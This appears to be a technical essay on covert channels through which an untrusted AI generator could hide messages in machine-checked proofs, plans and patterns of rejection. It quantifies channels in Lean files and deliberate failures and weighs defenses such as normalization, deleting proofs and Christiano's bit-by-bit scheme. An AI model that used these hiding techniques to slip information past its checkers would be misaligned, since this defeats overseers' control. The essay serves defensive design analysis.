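# Hidden messages in machine-checked proofs and plans, and in the pattern of rejections

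## How a checked answer can still carry a message

Several proposals for using advanced AI safely aim to avoid relying on trust in the AI. A powerful and possibly opaque system, the *generator*, submits an *artifact*, such as a proof, plan, policy or program. The artifact includes any certificate attached to it. A second program, the *checker*, is short enough for people to inspect in full. It compares the artifact with a *specification*, a formal statement of what is acceptable, and returns a *verdict* of accept or reject, sometimes with a reason. Only accepted artifacts are released.

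The checker determines whether an artifact meets the specification, but the generator can still vary which acceptable artifact it submits and when it submits one that fails. Both kinds of variation can carry information. A path like this, which the designers did not intend for communication, is a *covert channel*. The hidden information is its *payload*, whoever can read the payload is the *receiver*, and the channel's *capacity* is the most information, in bits, that it can carry per submission or per day.

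### The generator and the checker

The arrangement relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Yet a 300-line verifier can check any proof written for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, in time proportional to the length of its input. They infer that people can demand safety proofs from an AI system that nobody understands, and can rely on those proofs whatever the system's aims. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed a forerunner called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet stated requirements.

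*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition for this family of designs. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides assurance that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, for instance a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification.

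In the formal version, the AI is a *policy*, a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) that takes the sequence of past observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the designers may not know which single distribution is right. Where a formal proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues ask people to understand only the few hundred lines of code that check it, not the proof itself or the policy. This is much of the scheme's appeal, but it also means that a very long proof can pass from the generator into an archive, or into another machine, without anyone having read it.

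Designs of this kind have since become more concrete. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an untrusted source, such as a language model, drafts several control steps at a time for a battery or a power grid. A trusted core runs only the steps that pass its checks. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), the AI returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a published rule, for example in a tax computation.

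### Counting the choices

Avni and colleagues define compliance as a yes-or-no relation in which an input x and an output y comply with a rule φ exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. This definition doesn't limit how many outputs can comply for a given x. If M outputs comply, the generator may submit any of them, and the generator and receiver share a numbered list of them, then the receiver learns one number out of M from each submission, which is log₂ M bits. With 1,024 acceptable plans, that is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No code can carry more on average, because the receiver sees only which of the M outputs was submitted. Over n such submissions the total is at most n log₂ M bits, so a hundred plans a day could carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text.

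M has to count every acceptable output that the receiver can tell apart. The tax due on a given return may have only one correct value, in which case a receiver who sees only that figure gets no hidden message. If the receiver also sees the proof, M is the number of acceptable proofs. A proof with twenty independent choices between two valid steps has 2²⁰ versions, so it can carry 20 bits.

Writing a stricter specification reduces the channel's capacity slowly, because capacity is the logarithm of the number of artifacts that pass the check. Ruling out half of the 1,024 plans removes only one of the original 10 bits. Ruling out all but ten plans still leaves about 3.3 bits, and the capacity reaches zero only when a single plan remains.

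These figures are upper limits, because a generator may find only some of the acceptable artifacts in the time it has, and a receiver without the right code cannot read the message. But log₂ M does not depend on how good the checker is, so even a checker that never makes a mistake does not reduce it.

### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before they began checking AI systems' proofs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the program from reading files it shouldn't. It is harder to stop the program from passing on the data it must read to do its work. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

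Lampson's best-known example is the bill, which the service's owner must receive and in which the program can encode the customer's data as the amount charged. If a charge can be any whole number of cents from $0.01 to $10.24, each invoice can carry up to 10 bits to the owner and still look ordinary. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, he proposed *masking*, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines what goes into the channel. In this case, the customer would write the bill. He conceded that this seems absurd at first sight, but industrial purchasing works this way. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer (or an intermediary both trust) computes the price from them, and the vendor can refuse the order.

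Whether a refusal can leak the customer's data depends on who refuses. In Lampson's version, the service has the right to reject the call. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead has the service's owner accept or reject the bill. An owner who has seen only the bill reveals no secrets by rejecting it. A program that has already read the customer's data could base its decision on that data, and each reply would then carry up to one bit. Masking prevents the program from choosing the amount billed, but if the program keeps a veto, the veto is still a smaller channel.

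Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load that a program puts on a shared computer. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that was misused. Later usage is looser, and the broad definition given at the start covers both. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The generator and checker arrangement has an advantage over the time-sharing computers of 1973, at least in theory, because its list of intended interfaces is short: an artifact goes in and a verdict comes out. Designers have to deal separately with timing and hardware behaviour, which are not on that list. Where blocking a channel would take too many resources, Lampson suggested bounding its capacity instead, for customers who can tolerate some leakage.

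### The prisoners and the warden

Much of the later vocabulary comes from a story that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories told in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells can exchange messages only through the warden's agents, and the warden reads every message. He allows the exchange because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forgery. The prisoners accept these terms as long as they can authenticate each other's messages, and they try to agree on an escape plan by hiding messages in texts that look harmless. Simmons called the hidden path a *subliminal channel*. In a checked AI system, the generator corresponds to the prisoner who writes, the receiver to the prisoner who reads, and the checker and its operators to the warden.

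Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the problem behind the story to schemes for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which a host lets encrypted messages pass and wants to be sure that they contain only what the parties agreed. In his simplest example, every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected message and nothing else, and lets it through. The receiver notes which form it was and gains one extra bit. This is the count from above with M = 2.

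The two parties give up one bit of protection against forgery to send that hidden bit. In Simmons's example, a message has 48 bits of content and 16 bits of authentication, so 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts are genuine, and a random forgery passes with probability 2⁻¹⁶. A second valid form for every message doubles the genuine ciphertexts to 2⁴⁹ and raises the forger's chance to 2⁻¹⁵. Simmons went on to show that digital signatures offer channels with far more capacity without this loss. A generator of proofs or plans can also avoid the loss, because most specifications already allow many acceptable artifacts.

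### Two outlets and two directions

Lampson's bill and the veto over it correspond to the two ways information can leave a checked system. One is the accepted artifact. The other is the series of verdicts, because a generator that can produce a good artifact can usually also produce a bad one on purpose and so choose the verdict. There are 2ⁿ possible series of n accept-or-reject verdicts, so a series can carry up to n bits even if nobody outside sees an artifact. If the specification admits M answers, a receiver who sees both the accepted artifacts and the bare rejections can distinguish M + 1 outcomes per submission, which raises the capacity from log₂ M to log₂(M + 1) bits. The increase is negligible for M = 1,024, but for M = 1 the capacity goes from zero to one bit per submission.

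The controller that Zhou and colleagues built illustrates the second outlet. In their battery experiments, the untrusted source drafts four steps at a time, and the controller runs the longest stretch, from none to all four, that passes its tests of safety and cost. By spoiling a chosen step, the source could influence which of the five possible lengths runs, so anyone able to watch the lengths could receive up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per draft. The safety guarantee would still hold. One of their language models broke the constraints in 98 per cent of episodes when it ran the battery directly, but none of its violations took effect under the controller. A deliberately hostile source only made the controller fall back on its slow trusted solver at every step. The experiments measured violations, cost and speed, which the design is meant to control, but did not measure what an observer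 could infer from the pattern of fallbacks.

Information also flows both out to a receiver and back to the generator. Each verdict gives the generator information about the checker, the specification or the data behind them, and a verdict with reasons gives it more. Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program be memoryless, so that it carries nothing it learns in one call into the next. Developers give up that requirement when they train a generator on the verdicts on its outputs.

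A proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how the two directions can combine. They sketch an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and may only add to a library of proven facts. They argue that such an agent never faces an action that would meaningfully influence the real world, and never learns to communicate with people outside its formal work. This may well limit the agent's knowledge and goals, but the library is still an output, and the agent chooses every entry. In the training loop they outline, successful proofs become training material for the prover, so a later version of the system learns from what an earlier version chose to write.

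The receiver may be an employee who reads the proofs, a stranger who downloads them after publication, another AI system that takes them as input, a later run of the generator, or a machine that carries out a plan step by step. Designers can partly control who receives the proofs. Avni and colleagues, for example, commit each proof to a ledger in concealed form and reveal it only in an audit, which keeps the number of readers small. Any receiver also needs a way to decode the payload, which two runs of one model might have simply because they share the same weights. Schroeder de Witt argues that common knowledge about the world can help strategic agents coordinate on what to signal. Schroeder de Witt also argues that a single bit may be enough to do serious harm, so the possible harm is a separate question from the number of bits.

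### What a payload is not

A hidden payload can get out without any failure of verification, though the two are easy to confuse. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the software around it lets through only actions that comply with a policy. In its analysis, safety can fail because a proof does not go through, an effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy does not capture what its writers wanted. A bug in the checker would be a further case, and Moon and Varshney count the verification tool among the things that users must trust. A payload can get out even when the proof is valid, the checker works, and the artifact does what the specification requires, because the generator can still choose among artifacts that would pass. In the paper's test case, the agent may read only files inside one folder, but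 an agent that always obeys this rule still chooses which files to read and in what order.

A payload differs from the usual case of the third failure, in which a gap in the specification admits a bad plan and an expert who studied the plan could say what is wrong with it. A plan that carries a payload may have nothing wrong with it. Two generators can submit the same plan, down to the last character, one because the plan came first in its search and the other because it stands for the number 613, and only the second has sent a message. This also makes leaks hard to notice. As Lampson observed, a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. One could still object that a payload is a gap in the specification, because the designers' policy should have forbidden messages if they did not want them to get out. The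 objection has some force, since a specification can demand a single standard form, which shrinks M.

Whether there is a message depends on how the generator's choice would have changed if its secrets had been different, and no single artifact contains that information. A requirement that outputs not depend on secrets is therefore a *hyperproperty*, a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs. Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in a safety specification, so their definition of guaranteed safe AI can include this requirement. But to verify it, a checker would have to examine the generator itself, and checking artifacts was attractive because it made that unnecessary.

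## A machine-checked proof in Lean: names, comments, order and structure

Designers who cannot examine a generator can still reduce the number of artifacts it can choose from. Formal proofs are a good test of how far this can go, because the rules for accepting them are exact and public. This section uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, which is a system where people or machines write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Lean's checker is a small program called the *kernel*, and the specification is the statement of the theorem.

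### From source file to kernel

A generator usually submits a Lean proof as a text file. The file states and proves the theorem and any lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that lead up to it. Most proofs consist of *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction on n" from which Lean constructs the detailed proof. The file may also contain comments.

Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes a file. A parser turns the characters into syntax trees, which hold enough information to rebuild the original file, including its white space. An *elaborator* then expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and translates the result into a much smaller core language. The kernel checks only what the elaborator produces. Comments and layout never reach the kernel because the core language cannot represent them.

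The kernel receives a *proof term*. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type of natural numbers. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check a theorem, the kernel works out the proof term's type and tests whether it matches the theorem's statement, as ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers.

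The kernel finds the type by working through the term piece by piece. For example, when a term applies a function f to an argument a, the kernel infers the type of f, checks that it is a function type, infers the type of a, and checks that f accepts arguments of that type. Two types match if they are *definitionally equal*, which roughly means that fixed rules of computation make them the same. The kernel therefore needs no separate proof that 2 + 2 is 4. According to the Lean manual, a faulty tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because every tactic has to produce a term that passes this check.

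The check leaves many choices to whoever writes the proof. Each function in a term has a name for its variable, but ammkrn notes that only the *pretty printer*, which displays terms to people, uses that name. The kernel looks lemmas up by name, but a lemma can have any name that nothing else in the file has. It can go anywhere after the lemmas it refers to. The kernel checks a useless lemma in the same way as a useful one. If two tactics would both complete a step, the kernel accepts the result of either.

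### Counting the choices in one file

A file might contain 20 lemmas, none of which refers to another, and a final theorem that uses them all. The generator can put the lemmas in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the order alone can carry log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. If the generator can also choose any ten lower-case letters as the name of one lemma, the 26¹⁰ options add about 47 bits. If the proofs contain 50 places where either of two steps would work, those choices add another 50 bits. If the generator can append any subset of ten true but useless lemmas, that adds 10 more. These choices are independent, so the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up to about 168.

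Small changes to the example can change the total greatly. If the generator could freely name all 20 lemmas, the names would carry about 940 bits instead of 47. If each lemma depended on the one before it, only one order would be possible, so the order would carry no bits instead of 61. With two separate chains of ten lemmas, the generator could interleave the chains in 184,756 ways, which is 17.5 bits.

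Comments can be any length, so there is no limit to how much data they can hide. A character chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry about 6.6 bits, so a 1,000-character comment can carry about 6,570 bits, roughly forty times as much as everything else in the example. A reviewer could insist on short, sensible comments but could still miss a payload when reading the file. ammkrn warns that an adversary could use Unicode characters that look alike to conceal changes to key definitions. Such characters could also make two names differ invisibly.

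### Normalizing the proof

A trusted program can remove most of these choices by rewriting every accepted proof in a standard form and releasing that version instead of the original. To recount the bits after each stage of the rewriting, suppose the 50 interchangeable steps are of three kinds. In 20 of them, the two tactics produce the same proof term. In another 20, one option takes a detour that mechanical simplification can remove. In the last ten, the two options rely on different facts.

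| Step | Bits removed | Most bits left |
|---|---|---|
| File as submitted | none | 168, plus unlimited comments |
| Strip comments and layout, keep only the proof terms | all comments, and 20 bits of tactic choice | 148 |
| Replace names by positions | 47 | 101 |
| Delete unused lemmas | 10 | 91 |
| Sort the lemmas by a fixed rule | 61 | 30 |
| Reduce the proof terms | 20 | 10 |

The kernel can check the normalized proof again, so a bug in the normalizer can't turn a false theorem into an accepted one. But if the normalizer overlooks something that the generator can vary, the generator can still use it to hide a message, and the proof will still pass every check.

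Stripping comments does not remove all free text, because Lean's core language includes strings and whole numbers of any size. A proof term can define a string and never use it, and the kernel will accept the term as long as its type is right. The table assumes that the file contains no such strings. Reduction, the last step, would delete unused strings, but a normalizer that stops earlier needs a separate check for them.

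The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn devised the usual way to remove variable names. It replaces each variable with a number, now called a *de Bruijn index*, that counts the functions between the variable and the function that introduced it. In "take x, take y, return x", the final x becomes 1, and a final y would become 0. Renaming x then makes no difference. Lean's kernel already uses these numbers, but its terms keep the names for display. Carneiro's (2024) formal account of Lean's theory uses expressions with no variable names.

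Each variable in Lean's terms also has a bracket style, which affects only how the pretty printer displays it. ammkrn lists four styles, so the styles in a proof with 100 variables could carry 200 bits if the normalizer left them unchanged. De Bruijn's numbers don't cover the names of lemmas either, so the normalizer has to replace each name with the lemma's place in the list.

To remove unused lemmas, the normalizer starts at the main theorem, follows every reference, and deletes whatever it has not reached. It keeps any lemma that a proof mentions but doesn't need.

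Sorting needs a rule that gives the same result however the generator arranged the file. Sorting by statement works for the 20 independent lemmas, but sorting by name doesn't if the generator chose the names. If two lemmas have the same statement, the normalizer can keep just one. Where lemmas refer to one another, it can first sort those that refer to no others, then those that refer only to lemmas already in place, and so on. These steps don't remove the generator's decision to split the argument into these 20 lemmas, and in a longer proof that decision could by itself be a large channel.

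### What reduction leaves, and what it costs

Reduction carries out the computations that a term leaves undone. Suppose a proof first establishes a lemma A and then derives the theorem B from it. As a term, this proof is a function from proofs of A to proofs of B, applied to a proof of A. Reduction substitutes that proof of A wherever the function uses its argument, and the lemma disappears. Logicians call this use of a lemma a *cut* and the removal of all such uses *cut elimination*. A proof that uses the lemma and a proof that argues directly may reduce to the same *normal form*, a term with nothing left to compute. This accounts for 20 of the 30 bits left in the example.

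The other ten bits remain because proofs that differ in their ideas have different normal forms. For example, the proposition "if P, then if P, then P" has one proof that returns the first assumption and another that returns the second. In de Bruijn's notation, their bodies are 1 and 0. Neither has anything to compute, so both are already in normal form, and they are different. With k copies of the assumption there are k such proofs, so the choice of proof can encode log₂ k bits.

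Two proofs of the same theorem in ordinary mathematics can also have different normal forms. One example is the theorem that for every number n there is a larger prime. A version of Euclid's proof multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds one, and takes the smallest prime factor of the result. For n = 5 this gives 121, and so the prime 11. Another proof uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor, and takes the first prime factor larger than n. For n = 5 that is 17. If each proof constructs its prime explicitly, reduction doesn't change which prime that is, so the normal forms differ.

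Full reduction can also be impractical, because removing a lemma copies its proof into every place that used it. If each of 20 lemmas uses the previous one twice, and the theorem uses the last one twice, the fully expanded proof contains 2²⁰, or about a million, copies of the first lemma's proof.

In the worst case, removing lemmas makes a proof enormously longer. In 1979, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently found families of theorems that show this in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". As n increases, the proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while the shortest proofs without them grow like a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below it. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. Logicians call such growth *non-elementary* because no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound it. Storing repeated parts only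 once can remove a level from the tower, but the growth is still non-elementary. Lean's language can express the kind of reasoning that causes this growth, so no normalizer can finish quickly on every short Lean proof.

Lean's kernel avoids the problem by reducing expressions as little as it can. It unfolds definitions gradually while it compares two expressions, which ammkrn describes as much more efficient than reducing both completely. A normalizer would have to do the complete reduction that the kernel was designed to avoid.

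Lean's definitional equality also doesn't always divide terms into clean classes with one canonical form each. According to the Lean manual, this equality is not always transitive, so the kernel may fail to recognize a and c as equal even when it treats a as equal to b and b as equal to c. Some terms make the type checker run forever, although Lean's developers know of no case outside code written for that purpose. An operator could set a time limit, fully reduce the proofs that finish in time, and stop at sorting for the rest. But the generator would then influence which treatment a proof gets, and if the operator rejected slow proofs, the generator could cause rejections on purpose.

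Another way to allow only one proof is to require the shortest, breaking ties alphabetically. The generator then has no choice of accepted proof, but it is hard to know that no shorter proof exists. For a proof of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 50, a blind search would cover about 10¹⁷⁰ strings. In standard formal systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The generator could try to prove that its proof is the shortest, but this would usually be much harder than proving the theorem. In 2010, Paul Christiano proposed a scheme that avoids searching for the shortest proof by extracting a proof that nobody chose.

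The problem is easier for statements whose truth a known procedure can compute, such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5. Lean's *decide* tactic handles these by running the procedure, so the proof involves no invention and can have a fixed form. But a trusted program could find such a proof without the generator, so this helps least with the theorems for which people would want an advanced AI system.

### Keeping only the verdict

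A more drastic remedy is to delete the proof after checking it. A trusted person writes the statement, the generator submits a proof, and the kernel checks it. The system then passes on only the statement and one bit, accept or reject, so the generator can send at most one bit per submission, however much it hid in the file.

The idea of checking a proof without keeping it is half a century old and was originally a way to save memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, says the computer scientist Robin Milner ran into this problem in the early 1970s with a proof assistant called Stanford LCF, whose proofs easily filled the memory of a shared computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Milner made the successor, Edinburgh LCF, carry out the steps of each proof without recording them and keep only the theorem.

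Lean's logic allows the same treatment because of *proof irrelevance*, a rule defined in the Lean manual that makes any two proofs of the same proposition definitionally equal. The two proofs of "if P, then if P, then P" are equal under this rule, even though they don't reduce to the same form. No later theorem can depend on which of them the generator used, so a mathematician who builds on the result loses nothing logically when the proof is gone. The rule doesn't apply to data, so 38 and 39 are not equal even though both are natural numbers.

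Although Lean's kernel treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, a receiver can still tell them apart. A person who can open the file can see which proof it contains, and so can a tactic that inspects stored proofs. To close the channel, the system must delete the proof or keep it out of reach. Lean's recent module system does part of this for other reasons. Ullrich (2026) notes in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* that proofs are always private to the module (essentially, the file) that contains them. *The Module System* lists faster builds among the benefits, since changing a proof doesn't force Lean to rebuild other files. But anyone who has the source file can still read the proof.

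If the system deletes the proof and returns only an accept bit, people learn that a theorem holds but not why, and mathematicians often care more about why. In October 2026, OpenAI gave readers the full work to study when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A second, trusted model could write its own explanation of an argument before the system deletes the proof, but that explanation would still depend on the proof.

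The lemmas disappear too, and they may be worth more than the theorem. People can keep some of them by writing their statements in advance, as Lean users do in project plans called *blueprints*, and recording a verdict for each. The verdicts on 20 lemmas can carry at most 20 bits. This method keeps only lemmas that somebody thought of beforehand, so it loses any unexpected intermediate result, which might have been the most useful thing the generator found.

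Deleting proofs also prevents an operator from rechecking them after someone finds a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed two serious kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe the first, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it to get any statement accepted, but Lean's recommended way of checking suspicious proofs was not affected. Ramana Kumar found the second, in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. According to the notes for Lean (2026), it could be used to get any statement accepted even under the recommended procedure. An operator who had kept the proofs could recheck them all with the repaired kernel, but one who had kept only the accept bits would have to ask the generator for new proofs, which would give the generator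 another round of verdicts to influence.

One response is to run several independent checkers before deleting anything. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents Carneiro's checker, which is written in Lean, can verify the whole of Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. The developers of Lean also run a Kernel Arena, which tests independent checkers on a shared set of examples. Independent checkers are less likely to fail in the same way, but an adversary may be able to exploit a different bug in each. The July bug did not affect nanoda, a checker written in Rust, yet Kumar showed that a single proof term could exploit both that bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Keeping the proofs in sealed storage, open only to checking programs, would preserve the option of rechecking, but any hidden message would then stay secret only as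 long as the storage stayed sealed.

### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

An accept bit is useful only if the statement it refers to means what the reader thinks it means. Rute (2025) gives a simple example in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion among Lean users. A file can redefine the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication and then prove a theorem that Lean displays as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0. Rute found that the official tools available in May 2025 did not catch this. He worried that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning would stumble on such tricks, be rewarded for them, and learn to use them.

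The Lean manual now describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with potentially malicious ones. In the editor, blue check marks show that the kernel has accepted a proof under the definitions in the file and its imports. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes missing proofs, because Lean treats a gap as an extra axiom. A tool called lean4checker then replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that a program added without a check. None of these checks compares the theorem with a statement that somebody else wrote.

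Lean's *Comparator* does make that comparison. The trusted party writes a *challenge* file containing the theorem and a placeholder for its proof. The generator's *solution* file repeats the theorem and supplies the proof. Comparator builds each file in a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting terms. It then verifies that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list, and that the kernel accepts it. Operators can have nanoda check the proof as well. Rute's trick should fail when Comparator compares the definitions, because the plus sign would refer to different things in the two files.

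This kind of security takes computing time. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey argued that replaying a complete set of proofs suits high-profile results but is too slow for an AI training loop. Fully reducing every proof would presumably be even slower.

If a trusted person writes the entire challenge, and the system deletes the solution after checking it, the generator's choice of proof doesn't affect the output. A gap remains when the generator writes part of the output. Comparator supports *definition holes*, definitions that the challenge leaves blank for the solution to fill in. In one of its examples, the challenge asks for a natural number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37. Comparator accepts 38, but a proof for any larger number would be just as valid. If the operator capped the number at one million, the number could still carry almost 20 bits,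 and without a cap there is no limit. Deleting the proof doesn't help, because the user asked for the number and still receives it.

A solution can also fill a definition hole in a way that defeats the purpose of the challenge. Comparator's documentation describes a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, is true or false. The solution is supposed to fill the hole with "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. It could instead fill the hole with the hypothesis itself and trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore calls for a further check of every filled hole, possibly by a person. This check can rule out useless answers, but if several sensible answers remain, the generator can still choose among them.

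Lemmas raise the same problem. If the operator keeps the generator's lemmas but discards their proofs, the generator can still choose which lemmas to state and how to word them, for instance as a + b = c or b + a = c. Normalizing the statements would remove some of the differences in wording, but the generator would still choose what the lemmas are about. It would have the same choice in the growing library that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch.

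None of Lean's tools is designed to remove such choices, or those inside a proof. The file with 168 bits of free choice could pass all of these checks, however many comments it contained.

Comparator could serve as the last step before deletion, but its sandbox is there to protect the verdict and doesn't protect the operator's secrets. Building a Lean file can run code that the file's author wrote. According to Comparator's documentation, the sandbox lets this code read the entire file system and write to the project's build directory. To let only one bit out, an operator would have to run Comparator on a machine without confidential files and delete the build directory, logs and error messages along with the proof.

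## Getting a proof one bit at a time: Christiano's 2010 scheme

Deleting a proof after checking it removes any hidden message but also loses the argument. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposed a way to recover an argument from verdicts alone. The operator asks a long series of yes-or-no questions about the proof, each to a fresh generator, so each generator can influence only one verdict. Christiano later withdrew the scheme because its safety rests on an assumption about the generators' motives that he could no longer defend. Later work on unique answers repairs its weakest step, but only for some problems.

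### From a filter to a search

Christiano imagines a brilliant genie that hates humanity and sits in a bottle behind a filter. The genie stands for the generator and the filter for the checker. The bottle's owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie wants to be released more than it wants anything else, even the ruin of human society, and the owner can create new genies at will. In his preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano had suggested making the bottle by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while everything the program does stays encrypted.

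Suppose the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A filter that lets through only valid proofs is still dangerous, because a valid proof could also encode a threat that frightens its readers into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. Christiano's next step is a filter that reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the end, so the genie cannot signal by answering quickly or slowly.

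The owner can reconstruct a whole proof by learning one bit from each genie. The owner asks one genie for a proof that is one bit long, a new genie for a proof of two bits, and so on. A genie passes if it gives the filter a valid proof of the required form. Once a genie passes, the owner asks a new genie for a proof of the same length that begins with 0. If that genie fails, the proof must begin with 1. The owner finds each remaining bit in the same way. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find and, among proofs of that length, the alphabetically first.

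### A case with three acceptable strings

Suppose the checker accepts only the strings 011, 101 and 110. If a generator's answer went straight to a reader, the generator could send log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits by choosing among the three. The table shows the search when every generator does its best and when the generators are trying to produce 110.

| Question | Every generator does its best | The generators want 110 |
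|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length 1: fail | Length 1: fail |
| 2 | Length 2: fail | Length 2: fail |
| 3 | Length 3: pass | Length 3: pass |
| 4 | Begins with 0: pass | Begins with 0: fail on purpose |
| 5 | Begins with 00: fail, so 01 | Begins with 10: fail on purpose, so 11 |
| 6 | Is 010: fail, so 011 | Is 110: pass |

To reach 110, two generators have to fail questions they could have passed. The one asked about 0 could have submitted 011, and the one asked about 10 could have submitted 101. If only the first fails on purpose, the search ends at 101. A generator that passes can't influence the result through the string it submits. The third generator can submit any of the three strings, but the operator sees the same "pass" each time. If the last generator in the right-hand column also failed on purpose, the search would end at 111, and the checker would reject it in a final test.

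Christiano argued that no generator would make such a sacrifice. A generator can fake a failure but not a success, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. The operator destroys every generator that fails, so a generator that wants release above all will submit a proof whenever it can find one. He concluded that the generators would have no influence over which solution came out. The commenter jimrandomh described the aim as removing every degree of freedom except correctness. The scheme would still give no protection if nearly all solutions were harmful, as in Christiano's example of a world where almost every cure for cancer also wipes out humanity.

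Another commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, asked why a single generator couldn't just prove that its proof was the shortest. That is very hard to prove, so Christiano's search settles for the shortest proof the generators can find and relies on their motives to make them look for it.

### Isolating one solution with random constraints

The search needs about two questions per bit, so a proof of a trillion bits would take about two trillion questions. Christiano also described a version that needs about 80. The operator first finds the proof's length by repeated halving, asking for a proof of at most half a trillion bits and then raising or lowering the limit depending on the verdict. This takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

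There may be a huge number of proofs of that length, so the operator adds random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible strings. One might require bits 2, 5 and 9 to contain an even number of ones. If there are N solutions, k such constraints leave about N/2ᵏ. The operator uses another 40 or so questions to find the largest k at which a generator can still pass, which is close to log₂ N. Only one or two solutions should then remain. The last generator submits a complete proof, and the checker releases it on the reasoning that no other message could have passed.

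With the three strings above, the constraint "the first and third bits differ" eliminates 101. If the next constraint is "the first two bits differ", only 011 is left, and if it is "the first two bits are the same", only 110 is left. The operator's random draw now determines the string, instead of alphabetical order. The generator must not be able to influence the draw, or it could choose constraints that its preferred string satisfies.

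The number of solutions left also depends on chance. If each constraint independently has a one-half chance of eliminating each solution, and the operator keeps adding constraints until no generator can satisfy one more, exactly one solution is left about 72 per cent of the time. Otherwise the last generator can choose between two or more. The operator could ask another generator for two different solutions that both satisfy the constraints, and draw new constraints if it finds them. Christiano wrote that a careful version would make the chance of error negligible, though he gave only a rough sketch.

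Generators can also gain more from a deliberate failure in this version than in the slower search, which never releases a whole string from any generator. Suppose 1,024 strings of 15 bits are acceptable, and the operator starts by asking for one that satisfies eight constraints. About four strings do, but the generator fails on purpose. The search then settles on seven constraints, which leave about eight strings, so the last generator can send 3 bits through its choice among them.

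Christiano thought the argument was probably due to Vazirani. The same idea is behind a theorem of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, which *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) summarizes. The theorem concerns NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. One example is *satisfiability*, the task of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Valiant and Vazirani showed that satisfiability stays hard even when each formula has at most one solution, so having many solutions isn't what makes such problems hard. Their proof uses randomness to convert general formulas into ones with at most one solution.

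### Coordination without communication

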